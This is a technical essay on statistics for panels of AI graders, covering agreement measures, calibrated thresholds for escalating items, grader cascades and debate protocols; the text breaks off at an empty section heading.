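Studies of AI graders usually report agreement over a whole dataset. Cohen's kappa compares two graders and equals (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement). In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI models preferred the same response on 22 of 29 questions, or 76%. Chance agreement was about 51%, so kappa was 0.51. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with more than two graders, numeric scores and missing scores.

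Neither figure can be used to route individual items, because kappa would still be 0.51 if the two models had disagreed about seven different questions. The figures help an evaluator decide whether a panel is consistent enough to use, but they depend on what the study varied. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows this with simulated scores. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt had an alpha of 0.91 to 0.94. But when differences between prompts and models also counted as error, only 74% of the variance relevant to ranking the responses reflected real differences between the responses.

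### Three scores are a small sample

Three scores give a very rough estimate of how much a large number of similar graders would disagree about an item. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed one. For the scores 3, 8 and 9, the interval is 1.7 to 20, and the upper end is far beyond what a 10-point scale allows. With nine graders, the interval narrows to between 0.68 and 1.9 times the observed value.

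This imprecision alone can determine how an item is handled. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1.5 on every item, so no item is more contested than another. A rule averages the scores if the observed standard deviation is below 0.5, sends the item to an expert if it is above 2, and sends it to an adversarial check otherwise. With three graders, chance alone would lead the rule to average 10.5% of the items, send 72.6% to an adversarial check and send 16.9% to an expert.

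### The ends of the scale

Scores near the top or bottom of a scale have less room to differ. On a scale from 1 to 5, the variance cannot exceed (X - 1)(5 - X), where X is the mean score and the variance is the average squared distance from it. *A Mixed-Behavior Vote Model for Multimedia Subjective Quality Votes, Means, and Variances* (2026) reviews attempts to fit a scaled-down version of this curve to people's ratings of audio, video and images. The fitted variances were between about 4% and 25% of the maximum. The curve captures the main trend but not all of the voting behavior.

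*Formal Definition of QoE Metrics* (2016) gives the same relationship for a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of √(a(z - z²)), where z is the mean and a is the fitted fraction. If a is 0.1 and the scale runs from 1 to 10, the standard deviation is 1.4 for an average score of 5.5 but only 0.9 for an average of 9. Flagging every output with a standard deviation above 1 would therefore flag typical mediocre outputs but not typical good ones.

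Suppose three graders score each item out of 10, and an item goes to an expert only when the range of its scores is above 4. No item with an average above 8.3 can then reach the expert, because the highest scores that meet the rule are 5, 10 and 10. The responses in *The Coin Flip Judge?* averaged 9.3 and 9.4, so this rule would hardly ever have sent any of them to an expert.

One remedy is to divide the variance by the largest variance possible for scores with the same average. The scores 5, 5, 8 and the scores 7, 10, 10 have the same variance, but it is 10% of the maximum for the first set and 25% for the second, so the second disagreement is more unusual.

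### Disagreement that comes from strictness

If three graders have strictness offsets of -2, 0 and +1 and otherwise agree perfectly, the range of their scores is always 3. With thresholds of 1 and 4, every item would go to an adversarial check because 3 falls between them.

Sunkavalli's study of twelve essay graders shows how much of the disagreement can come from this source. Its variance estimates imply the following breakdown of the differences between the models' scores for the same essay:

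| Source of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Some models are stricter overall | 42% |
| Models differ about the particular essay | 36% |
| A model's score varies between runs | 19% |
| Some models are stricter on certain essay topics | 3% |

Only about a third of the disagreement was a stable difference of opinion about the essay. Subtracting each model's offset would reduce the typical spread from 98 to 75 points out of 1000. Evaluators should make this correction before calculating any disagreement statistic.

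As with the debate speeches, a grader's strictness can depend on the quality of the work. Sunkavalli tested this on four sets of English essays that two trained people had each scored. On two sets, the models were harsher toward better essays. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Where strictness varies with quality, a single offset per grader would leave some false disagreement.

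### Randomness, wording and difficulty

After the offsets are removed, the remaining disagreement has several causes, including each grader's own randomness. *The Coin Flip Judge?* also had its two models compare the same pairs of responses 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that question. The randomness was concentrated in certain questions. The median rate across questions was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but each model's rate exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 questions. At a temperature of 0, a setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's output, the average rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

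The models' repeated scores for a single response had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so three such scores have an expected range of about 1.0. A one-point gap among three graders is therefore no larger than one grader might produce over three runs. The study used pairs of similarly good responses, so verdicts were more likely to change at random than if one response had been clearly better.

An evaluator who runs each grader only once cannot tell random variation in scores from consistent disagreement between graders. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of how large benchmarks need to be, makes this point and uses three runs per grader. Repeated runs show whether a grader gives the same score each time, but each run costs money.

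Graders may also read their instructions differently. When *The Coin Flip Judge?* reworded its prompt without changing the meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each majority came from only 20 runs. If a panel disagrees because the rubric is unclear, rewriting the rubric will help more than sending individual items to an expert.

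Difficult items are another cause, but the relationship between difficulty and disagreement isn't simple. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, to ask whether people and AI graders have trouble with the same items. In the simplest such model, a grader of ability θ is right about an item of difficulty b with probability 1 / (1 + e^-(θ - b)). Suppose three graders have an ability of 2 and err independently on each item:

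| Difficulty of the item | Chance that each grader is right | Chance that the three disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 31% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 12% | 31% |

The graders disagree most often on items of medium difficulty. They disagree no more often on the hardest items than on the easiest, but most of their verdicts on the hardest items are wrong.

Finally, qualified people may also disagree about an item, as they did about some of the Thai bar-exam answers. The panel's disagreement then fairly reflects the item, and neither repeated runs nor better graders will remove it.

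### A test in which only the grader changed

Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, separated some of these causes in a wargame with an AI referee. The study covers 378 actions by scripted players in nine games. A player states the odds that an action will succeed, the grader turns them into a target number, and a 20-sided die decides the outcome. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed, so any change in an outcome came from the grader.

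Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each graded the actions by two methods. Under the "Semi-Rigid" method, they started from the rulebook's target and could adjust it. Under the "Free" method, they set the target themselves. Epstein then broke down the variance in the chances of success that the two models assigned:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| The action itself | 34.0% |
| Grading method | 0.2% |
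| Which model graded | 1.0% |
| Combination of method and model | 5.6% |
| Everything else | 59.2% |

Neither model was much more generous than the other on average. They mainly differed about which actions should succeed, and these differences fall under "everything else" along with random variation between runs. They also interpreted the Semi-Rigid instructions differently. Gemini kept the rulebook's target in 92.9% of its rulings, while Opus kept it in 16.4%.

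Epstein also ran the same graders again. Under the Semi-Rigid method, a second run changed 2.9% of outcomes for Opus and 6.1% for Gemini. Under the Free method, it changed 15.9% and 13.5%. Replacing one model with the other changed 7.7% of outcomes under the Semi-Rigid method and 17.5% under the Free method, about 3 percentage points more than expected from variation between runs alone. Nine games are too few to confirm that difference. With the Free method's loose instructions, variation between runs could account for most of the disagreement between the two models. The study has no correct answers to compare the grades with, so it cannot show which method is more accurate.

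A panel of four models also graded the actions by the Free method. Epstein expected the panel to change the rulebook's outcome more often when its members disagreed more. The panel changed 9.1% of outcomes when the spread was narrow, 10.9% when it was medium and 10.5% when it was wide, and the correlation between spread and change was 0.02. This is evidence against using the spread to find unusual rulings, but weaker evidence against using it to find errors, because an outcome that differs from the rulebook's isn't necessarily wrong.

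When graders return several numbers, an evaluator should measure disagreement on the quantity that decides the result. On one action, the panel's four models set targets of 14, 11, 17 and 12 for a die roll, but they also added bonuses of 3, 3, 9 and 6 to the roll. Together, these numbers gave the action a 50%, 65%, 65% and 75% chance of success, so the models agreed much more closely than it appears from the targets alone.

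### How well disagreement predicts errors

Sinha and colleagues could check their dispersion statistic against correct answers. They recorded the dispersion of each reasoning step and whether the full chain reached the right answer. On two benchmarks, a step from a wrong chain had a higher dispersion than a step from a right one 65% and 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For ordinary variance, the figures were 58% and 57%.

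Dispersion is a real but weak sign of a bad step. Of the steps that the system rejected, 48% on one benchmark and 73% on the other came from chains that reached the right answer. A wrong chain can contain many sound steps, so this test may understate how well dispersion identifies a bad step.

Filtering by variance gave lower accuracy than ignoring disagreement. Across six benchmarks, the model's accuracy averaged 68.70% when the system chose the step with the highest mean score, and 67.65% when it first rejected steps with high variance. The full VERDICT method reached 70.15%. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* likewise found variance a weak guide to correctness. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when all the graders are confidently wrong.

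### Why larger panels disagree more

Some disagreement is unavoidable even among good graders. An 18th-century result about majority votes shows that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that the group also becomes almost certain to look divided.

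In their model, K advisers answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 - p. They call the result "visible dissent" if at least two advisers are on each side. Its probability is

1 - q^(K-1) (Kp + q) - p^(K-1) (Kq + p).

The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. The formula applies to panels of at least four, since three advisers cannot have two on each side. For advisers who are right 80% of the time, the results are:

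| Advisers | At least one dissents | At least two on each side | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 0% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 67% | 26% | 94.2% |
| 9 | 87% | 56% | 98.0% |
| 20 | 99% | 93% | 99.8% |

The last two columns both approach 100%, at rates that depend on the advisers' accuracy. With K advisers of accuracy p, and q = 1 − p, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))^K and the chance of near-unanimity roughly like p^K. These rates are equal when p² = 4pq, which gives p = 0.8. At or above that accuracy, a correct majority is always more likely than visible dissent. Below it, visible dissent eventually becomes more likely, first at 32 advisers for an accuracy of 0.75, at 14 for 0.7 and at 6 for 0.6.

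An evaluator can't use the crossing point to decide when to distrust a verdict, because a divided panel can still be right. The size of the majority is more useful. If three independent graders are each right 80% of the time, a unanimous verdict is right 98.5% of the time, while a two-to-one verdict is right 80% of the time, the same as a single grader's.

The result does cause problems for fixed thresholds. Under a rule that escalates every item with two dissenting votes, a larger panel will escalate more items even as its majority verdicts become more accurate. The share of dissenting votes, however, settles near q in a large panel. With graders who are right 80% of the time, a threshold of 10% on that share would eventually escalate every item, and a threshold of 30% would escalate none.

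Real items vary in difficulty, so a large panel's dissenting share carries information about each one. But a 10% minority looks the same whether the graders are right or wrong 90% of the time on that kind of item. Sasahara and colleagues also simulated correlated advisers. With 14 advisers and an accuracy of 0.7, a correlation of 0.5 reduced visible dissent from 95% of items to 63%. A threshold chosen for one panel may therefore escalate far too many items or too few with another, even if the individual graders are equally accurate.

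## When should a score be accepted and when passed on?

An evaluator should pass an item on if accepting its aggregate would cost more, on average, than reviewing it. If p is the probability that the aggregate is wrong, the condition is

p × cost of an error > cost of a review.

If an expert review costs $5 and a wrong score costs $40, the evaluator should send an item to an expert when its aggregate score is more than 12.5% likely to be wrong (5 / 40 = 0.125). About 9% of the unanimous verdicts in Kohli's study were wrong, so the evaluator should accept verdicts like those at these prices. If a wrong score cost $100 instead, the threshold would be 5%, and the evaluator should send them all to an expert.

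This calculation assumes that a review always finds the right answer. If the expert is wrong on 5% of items, a review only reduces the chance of an error from p to 5%, and the threshold rises to 17.5%. A review by another AI grader is much cheaper, but it prevents only the errors that the second grader doesn't repeat. If the second grader repeats 80% of the first one's errors, the review can remove at most a fifth of them.

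### From disagreement to a probability of error

Some systems skip the probability and use a cutoff on the disagreement statistic itself. In *Who judges the judges?* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI outputs for compliance with regulations, the GOVLLM system sends an output to a person when the variance of the graders' scores reaches a threshold that the operator chooses. The reasoning is that high variance may mean the law itself is unclear about the output. That is a sensible reason to ask a person, but it doesn't tell the operator where to set the threshold. The scores 3, 8 and 9, for example, don't show whether aggregates with that much variance are wrong 5% or 50% of the time.

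Better statistics have the same limitation. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) combines three signals about a panel's decision, including how much it changes when the input changes slightly, into a risk score. Across five benchmarks, the score ranked errors better and identified some on which the panel largely agreed. But it uses no human labels, so an evaluator still has to find out how often decisions with a given score are wrong.

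This requires a calibration set. The table uses invented numbers for 500 items scored by both people and a panel. The panel's average counts as wrong if it differs from the human score by more than a point. The last three columns show the results if the evaluator accepts every item up to that row and sends the rest to an expert who is always right. Coverage is the share of items accepted.

| Range of the panel's scores | Items | Wrong | Coverage | Errors among accepted items | Cost of reviews and errors |
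|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 12 (8%) | 30% | 8.0% | $2,230 |
| 1 | 150 | 15 (10%) | 60% | 9.0% | $2,080 |
| 2 | 100 | 13 (13%) | 80% | 10.0% | $2,100 |
| 3 or 4 | 60 | 12 (20%) | 92% | 11.3% | $2,280 |
| 5 or more | 40 | 14 (35%) | 100% | 13.2% | $2,640 |

Plotting the fifth column against the fourth gives the curve of error against coverage. If the range were unrelated to errors, the curve would be flat at 13.2%. The more the curve falls as coverage decreases, the more useful the range is for routing. In this example, no cutoff on the range can bring the error below 8%, the error rate when all the graders agree.

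The cheapest policy is to accept items with a range of 0 or 1. Reviewing the 100 items with a range of 2 costs $500 and prevents 13 errors, which would cost $520. Whether to accept a group of items therefore depends on that group's error rate, here 13%, and not on the average error rate among all accepted items. An evaluator who only kept that average below 12.5% could also accept the items with a range of 3 or 4, although 20% of them are wrong.

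### Trust or Escalate

The error rates in such a table are estimates, so an evaluator who picks the most permissive threshold that seems to work will often underestimate its error rate. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method that accounts for this. It applies to pairwise comparisons and counts a verdict as right if it matches the preference of most human annotators.

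1. **Estimate the grader's confidence.** The grader sees a few examples of one person's preferences and gives a probability that each response is better. It repeats this with examples from other people, usually five in all. The confidence is the average probability of the response that comes out ahead. If the five probabilities for response A are 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.6 and 0.85, the grader chooses A with a confidence of 0.82.
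2. **Choose a threshold.** The evaluator picks a maximum error rate α and tests thresholds on a calibration set, starting with the strictest.
3. **Grade new items.** If the grader's confidence reaches the threshold, its verdict stands. If not, the item goes to a stronger grader with its own threshold. If no grader is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

Jung and colleagues call the first step "Simulated Annotators". They compared it with the probability the grader assigns to its verdict under a single prompt. With GPT-4-turbo on a set of chat responses, that probability differed from the actual rate of agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points, and the simulated annotators reduced the gap to 9.5. The gap still fell to 11.3 points when the example preferences were random, so most of the improvement didn't come from imitating people.

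The second step uses an upper confidence bound. Suppose n calibration items pass a threshold and k of their verdicts are wrong. The bound is the highest true error rate R at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors is still at least δ:

P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ.

The evaluator moves to more permissive thresholds as long as the bound stays at or below α, and stops at the first failure.

The same test works with a panel's range in place of confidence. With α set to 12.5% and δ to 10%, the numbers in the table give a bound of 11.6% for items with a range of 0, 11.5% for a range of up to 1 and 12.2% for a range of up to 2. The bound for a range of up to 4 is 13.4%, which is above α, so the evaluator stops and accepts items with a range of up to 2. The observed error rate for a range of up to 4 is 11.3%, which is below α, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above it.

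By starting with the strictest threshold, the evaluator can try many thresholds without correcting for the number of tests. The evaluator can accept a bad threshold only if the earliest bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. Therefore, for at least 1 - δ of possible calibration sets, at least 1 - α of the accepted verdicts will agree with people.

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade, which is a sequence of graders from cheapest to most expensive. It began with Mistral-7B, continued with GPT-3.5-turbo and ended with GPT-4-turbo. They used 500 calibration items, set δ to 10% and repeated each test with 1,000 random splits of the data. A higher target meant lower coverage:

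| Target agreement with people | Coverage on summaries | Coverage on chatbot comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 96.0% | 100% |
| 80% | 77.9% | 79.1% |
| 85% | 67.6% | 63.2% |
| 90% | 55.7% | 48.1% |

With a 90% target on the summaries, the cascade reached the target in 90.8% of the splits, consistent with its guarantee. Two simpler methods using GPT-4-turbo alone did much worse. Accepting every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9 reached the target in 42.0% of splits. Choosing the threshold from the observed error rate, without the upper bound, reached it in 47.5%, because a threshold that barely meets a target on one sample will miss it on another about half the time.

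Simulated annotators can also cancel out the savings from using cheaper graders. In the chatbot test with an 85% target, *Trust or Escalate* reports that using five simulated annotators per grader cost 2.8 times as much as running GPT-4 once on every item. Using one per grader cost 0.66 times as much as the GPT-4 run and reduced coverage only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average over accepted items. If 80% of those items are chat responses with 95% agreement and 20% are mathematical answers with 70% agreement, the average is 90%, which meets a 90% target. An evaluator who needs 90% on mathematics has to calibrate on mathematics separately.

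A calibrated threshold is reliable only for items like those in the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild change by calibrating on the outputs of some chatbots and grading those of others, with prompts and annotators from the same source. The cascade still reached its targets in more than 90% of splits, although coverage at the 90% target fell from 48.1% to 31.8%. A new rubric or kind of task could make the old threshold much too permissive.

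A verdict can also agree with people's judgments and still be wrong. If the annotators and the graders both prefer long answers, verdicts that follow this preference count as correct.

Still, labels let a threshold account for shared error on average, while a threshold on disagreement alone puts no limit on the error rate. Suppose a badly worded rubric causes the panel in the table to make a shared error, so that 45 of the 150 items with a range of 0 are wrong instead of 12. The ranges don't change, so a rule based only on the range still accepts the same items. The calibrated test finds an error rate of 30% at its first step and accepts nothing. But even the calibrated test can't identify which of the 150 items are wrong.

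### When confidence ranks items badly

A threshold works well only if more confident verdicts are more often right. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that this is sometimes untrue for simulated annotators, so they trained a small neural network to estimate confidence instead. The network learns from pairs of items, one where the grader agreed with people and one where it disagreed. Training penalizes the network unless its confidence for the first item exceeds its confidence for the second by a margin, which the method adjusts during training.

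They tested it with a target of 85% agreement and a δ of 10%, so the target should have been met in at least 90% of runs. These are the results for a cascade that ended with GPT-OSS-120B:

| Dataset | Target met, simulated annotators | Target met, trained network | Coverage, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 90.8% | 94.8% | 38.4% |
| Chatbot Arena (chatbot comparisons) | 90.2% | 92.7% | 56.4% |
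| TL;DR (summaries) | 73.6% | 79.2% | 47.6% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 46.9% | 51.6% | 36.9% |

The network did better on every dataset but fell well short of the promised rate on two of them. It also needs a lot of data and computation. Jin and colleagues used about 3,000 extra training examples per dataset, and the network's input includes the result of a separate grader run for every possible subset of each person's examples. Five people with five examples each would require 155 runs per item.

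Jin and colleagues attribute missed targets to confidence that doesn't rise steadily with agreement, but this can't be the whole explanation. For a single grader, the sequential test is valid even if confidence ranks items badly, because the test should then stop early and accept few items. Random variation in the test data can lower the measured success rate somewhat, but hardly from 90% to 52%. Either some other condition of the guarantee must have failed on HH-RLHF, or the experiment departed from the procedure. Until someone knows which, evaluators should check a calibrated threshold on a second set of labeled items before relying on it.

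The ranking problem gets worse when a grader chooses among more than two responses, because it must split its probability among all of them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, measured how often a stricter threshold gave lower agreement than a looser one. For Qwen2.5-72B on summaries, this happened in 14% of threshold comparisons when there were 5 candidates and 34% when there were 20. A rate of 50% would mean that confidence was useless for ranking.

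Their solution has two stages. First, the evaluator checks where the human favorite falls in the grader's ranking of the responses to each calibration item, and finds a number k such that the favorite is among the top k at least 1 - α of the time. Then the grader chooses from a shortlist of k responses, and its choice is accepted only if it beats the runner-up by a large enough margin. The sequential test sets this margin, with a maximum error rate of ε when the favorite is on the shortlist.

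The combined guarantee is an agreement rate of at least (1 - ε)(1 - α), or 81% if both error rates are 10%. It also assumes that the shortlist leaves out the human favorite no more often on accepted items than on others, which Li, Zhou and colleagues support with experiments rather than a proof. In the reported tests, ranking failures fell to 8% or less in both stages.

### Looking for evidence before asking a person

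Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, apply the same approach to factual questions, where a grader may be unsure because it doesn't know the answer. Their system has two thresholds:

1. The grader decides from memory whether an answer is correct. If its uncertainty is low enough, the verdict stands.
2. Otherwise, the system searches the web and the grader decides again with the results in its prompt. If its uncertainty is now below a second threshold, the new verdict stands.
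3. If not, the system marks the item for human review. The study didn't carry out this last step.

This is the calibrated method closest to the three-way rule, but it uses one grader's uncertainty instead of a panel's disagreement, and a web search instead of an adversarial check as its middle stage. With a maximum error rate of 20%, Qwen3-14B accepted about 45% of verdicts without a search on one set of trivia questions. Badshah and colleagues report that using both thresholds gave higher coverage than either way of grading alone, while keeping errors at the target rate.

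Choosing two thresholds together makes the guarantee harder to establish. The evaluator searches all pairs and picks the one with the highest coverage among those whose upper bound stays below the target. With 100 candidates for each threshold, there are 10,000 pairs, and some will pass by luck. The proof covers only a pair fixed in advance, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that divides δ by the number of pairs. With 10,000 pairs, a δ of 5% becomes 0.0005% for each pair, which makes the test much harder to pass.

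### A cascade that matches a strong grader

Thresholds can also save money when the next stage is a stronger AI grader. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes the general form, in which the first model whose confidence reaches its threshold supplies the answer. This rule doesn't depend on whether the next model is likely to do better, and two studies from 2026 show why that matters.

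Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested a cascade with two graders. The first was Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The second was GPT-6 Astra, which cost 277 times as much per verdict. Jev compared each pair of responses in both orders, and the system averaged its probabilities. If the higher average was at least 0.9, the system accepted Jev's verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra decided without seeing Jev's verdict.

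The threshold of 0.9 was chosen using 96 labeled pairs, then tested on 1,610 others. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, while JudgeBench is harder.

| Test set | Jev alone | GPT-6 alone | Cascade | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340 pairs) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270 pairs) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |

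On JudgeBench, the cascade kept 99% of GPT-6's accuracy and saved a third of the cost. The saving was smaller than on RewardBench because Jev was confident less often. Li, Miao and colleagues also ran a live test on 570 pairs from two new sources, with thresholds chosen from 100 labeled pairs each. Jev was right on 76.1% of the pairs, and the cascade matched GPT-6's 90.2% exactly. It sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, so it saved only a quarter of the cost.

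The study also shows how easy it is to choose a bad threshold. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-6 as the second grader, the same 96 pairs led to a threshold of 0.7. This raised accuracy by 0.8 points on RewardBench but lowered it by 4.8 on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of the pairs. In simulations with GPT-6, thresholds based on the observed loss of accuracy lowered accuracy by more than the permitted two points in 40 to 50% of draws. Using a lower confidence bound and about 100 labels reduced this share to about 5%, and setting separate thresholds for the two benchmarks reduced it to under 1%.

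Benchmark labels can also be wrong, so one team member reviewed disputed items without seeing the labels or the graders' verdicts. From a sample of 990 items, the reviewer checked all 163 on which Jev or GPT-6 disagreed with the benchmark, plus 20 control items. Of the 69 JudgeBench items on which the two graders disagreed with each other, the reviewer agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and Jev on one, and could not decide on the rest. Of the 29 such items on RewardBench, the reviewer agreed with GPT-6 on 17 and Jev on 5. The cascade's small lead over GPT-6 on RewardBench may therefore be partly due to faulty labels.

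HaluEval tests whether evidence supports an answer. The reviewer examined 26 of its items that both graders had apparently got wrong, and found that the evidence did not support the benchmark's label on 24 of them. A calibration set with such labels would make the graders look worse than they are and lead to unnecessary escalation.

No threshold helps if confidence is unrelated to accuracy. When Jev judged general responses without reference text, it was right only 53.5% of the time, but its average confidence was 0.91 and was as high for wrong verdicts as for correct ones. The first grader also has to be reasonably accurate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a cascade whose first grader performed near chance and passed on 92 to 100% of items, so the cascade saved almost no work.

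### Errors that the next grader repeats

Rao and Callison-Burch reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They tested Jev and a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, on nine sets of items with human ratings, including essays, dialogues and medical advice. Items that were passed on went to one of three lower-priced language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

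One comparison covered each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with graded scales. On the same items, the three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts and the Decider's in 86.5%. If the errors had been independent, the rates would have been about 50% and 48%.

Cascades therefore added little accuracy. The largest gain over the best single grader was 2.7 points with Jev first and 1.7 with the Decider first, even though Rao and Callison-Burch gave each cascade the threshold that worked best on the test items, which no evaluator could know in advance. Replacing the language models with more expensive ones from the same companies didn't help. Gains with the Decider first were small partly because the Decider was already the best single grader on most sets.

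Some of these errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed. On such items, the language models and Jev may have repeated a defensible minority view.

### How both results can be true

The two studies use different yardsticks. Li, Miao and colleagues ask whether a cascade can match its second grader, and Rao and Callison-Burch ask whether it can beat the best grader available. The answer to both depends on the items that the cascade keeps, meaning those on which the first grader's verdict stands:

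cascade's accuracy - second grader's accuracy = A - B.

A is the share of all items that the cascade keeps and only the first grader gets right. B is the share that it keeps and only the second grader would have got right. Escalated items cancel out because the second grader decides them either way, and so do errors that both graders make.

Suppose a cascade accepts the first grader's score on 700 of 1,000 items and passes the other 300 to the second grader. On the 700, only the first grader is right on 10, only the second is right on 12, and both are wrong on 40. The cascade therefore gets two fewer items right than the second grader would alone, a loss of 0.2 percentage points. If the second grader is right on 900 items overall, the cascade is right on 898, which is 99.8% of the second grader's accuracy. The 40 shared errors don't affect this comparison, but they are still in the results.

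Shared errors therefore make it easier for a cascade to match its second grader and harder to beat it. The data from *JEV-as-a-Judge* fit this explanation. Jev gave 2,332 items a confidence of 1, and Jev and GPT-6 were both right on 97.8% of them. They were either both right or both wrong on all but two, so GPT-6 shared nearly all of Jev's roughly 50 apparent errors, although some were probably faulty labels. A cascade that accepts Jev's scores on these items loses almost no accuracy compared with GPT-6 and corrects almost none of the errors.

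The models used as second graders also differed in strength. On the full set of 350 JudgeBench pairs, GPT-6 corrected 60 of the 75 errors that Jev made when it saw each pair once, so escalation was worth paying for. In Rao and Callison-Burch's main comparison, the cheaper language models were significantly more accurate than Jev in only 4 of 27 tests. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't try a model as strong as GPT-6, so it's unknown whether one would correct more errors on essays and dialogues.

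Both studies found that cascades save money. In Rao and Callison-Burch's main comparison, a cascade starting with Jev could match the best language model for less than half its cost on seven of the nine sets. If an evaluator also wants to correct shared errors, they need a reviewer who gets different items wrong, and they have to send that reviewer some of the items the first grader was confident about.

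## Does an adversarial check settle a contested score?

The three-way rule sends an item to an adversarial check when its scores are moderately far apart. With thresholds of 1 and 4, scores of 5, 7 and 8 have a range of 3, so a model argues against the score before the evaluator accepts it. This check can correct errors, but it can also persuade the graders to change a score that was right.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, suppose the panel is right on a share a of the contested items. If the check corrects a share r of the wrong verdicts and overturns a share w of the right ones, accuracy on these items changes by

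(1 - a) × r - a × w.

Suppose a verdict has an 80% chance of being right, as when three independent graders, each 80% accurate, split two to one. An adversarial check then improves accuracy only if it is more than four times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to overturn a right one. If it overturns 10% of right verdicts, it must correct more than 40% of wrong ones.

### Three protocols

One protocol uses a critic, a defender and a deciding model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a version of it:

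1. A model writes an answer to a problem.
2. A critic reads the answer and states whether it agrees.
3. The first model defends its answer while the critic argues for its own view. They write at the same time, so neither sees the other's argument until the next round.
4. After two rounds, a weaker model reads the problem, the answer and the arguments, and rules the answer correct or incorrect.

To check a contested score, the defender would argue for the score instead of for an answer.

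In the Delphi protocol, named after a method for polling human experts, the graders read one another's reasons and score the item again, with no separate model deciding the result. Bousetouane's ProofAgent Harness offers this as a setting. Three graders, one told to be rigorous, one lenient and one contrarian, score an AI agent's behavior from 0 to 10 on each criterion. If the gap between the highest and lowest scores on a criterion exceeds a threshold, the graders see one another's reasons and rescore it. Another setting allows several rounds of discussion. The software also gives each result a confidence equal to 1 minus a tenth of the remaining gap.

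Scores of 5, 7 and 8 have a confidence of 0.7. Confidence rises to 0.9 whether the graders move to 7, 7 and 8 or to 5, 5 and 6, so the increase shows only that they have moved closer together. Bousetouane's experiments used the discussion setting but did not compare the resulting scores with the first-round scores, so they don't show whether the extra rounds improved accuracy.

In an open debate, every grader sees the whole discussion and can change its verdict in each round. Hu and colleagues used seven copies of the same model. Their debate ended when all seven agreed, or with a majority vote after ten rounds.

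### When to stop a debate

Ten rounds with seven graders require 70 model calls, so Hu and colleagues also designed a rule for stopping early. After each round t, they count how many of the k graders are right on each item in a batch. They then fit these counts, S(t), with a mixture of two distributions:

S(t) ~ w × BB(k, α₁, β₁) + (1 - w) × BB(k, α₂, β₂).

BB is the beta-binomial distribution, which describes the number of right verdicts when the graders' accuracy varies. Having two components lets the model describe a batch in which the graders do well on some items and badly on others. The weight w and the α and β values are fitted again after every round. They give a curve F(t, x), the estimated probability that accuracy is at most x. The rule compares the curves from successive rounds:

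D(t) = the largest value of |F(t, x) - F(t - 1, x)| for any x between 0 and 1.

The debates stop when D(t) has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. In 22 combinations of model and dataset, this happened after two to eight rounds. Stopping early never lowered accuracy by more than about 1 percentage point compared with the full ten rounds.

However, computing the counts S(t) requires knowing the right answers, so an evaluator can use the rule on a calibration set to choose a fixed number of rounds, but not to decide when to end a debate about a new item.

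The debates had mixed results. Debate beat a majority vote of the same seven graders in 15 of the 22 combinations, lost in six and tied in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model, gained 0.8 to 4.1 points on all six datasets. But only five of the 22 differences exceeded the margin of error that Hu and colleagues report for the debate result, and three of those five were losses.

Debate also removes the disagreement that routing depends on. On JudgeBench, the graders' first verdicts were often split, but by the second round all seven usually agreed, whether they were right or wrong. Unanimity after a debate is therefore much weaker evidence than unanimity among graders who haven't seen one another's verdicts. An evaluator who runs a debate should keep the original scores and use them to measure disagreement.

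### Debates that lowered accuracy

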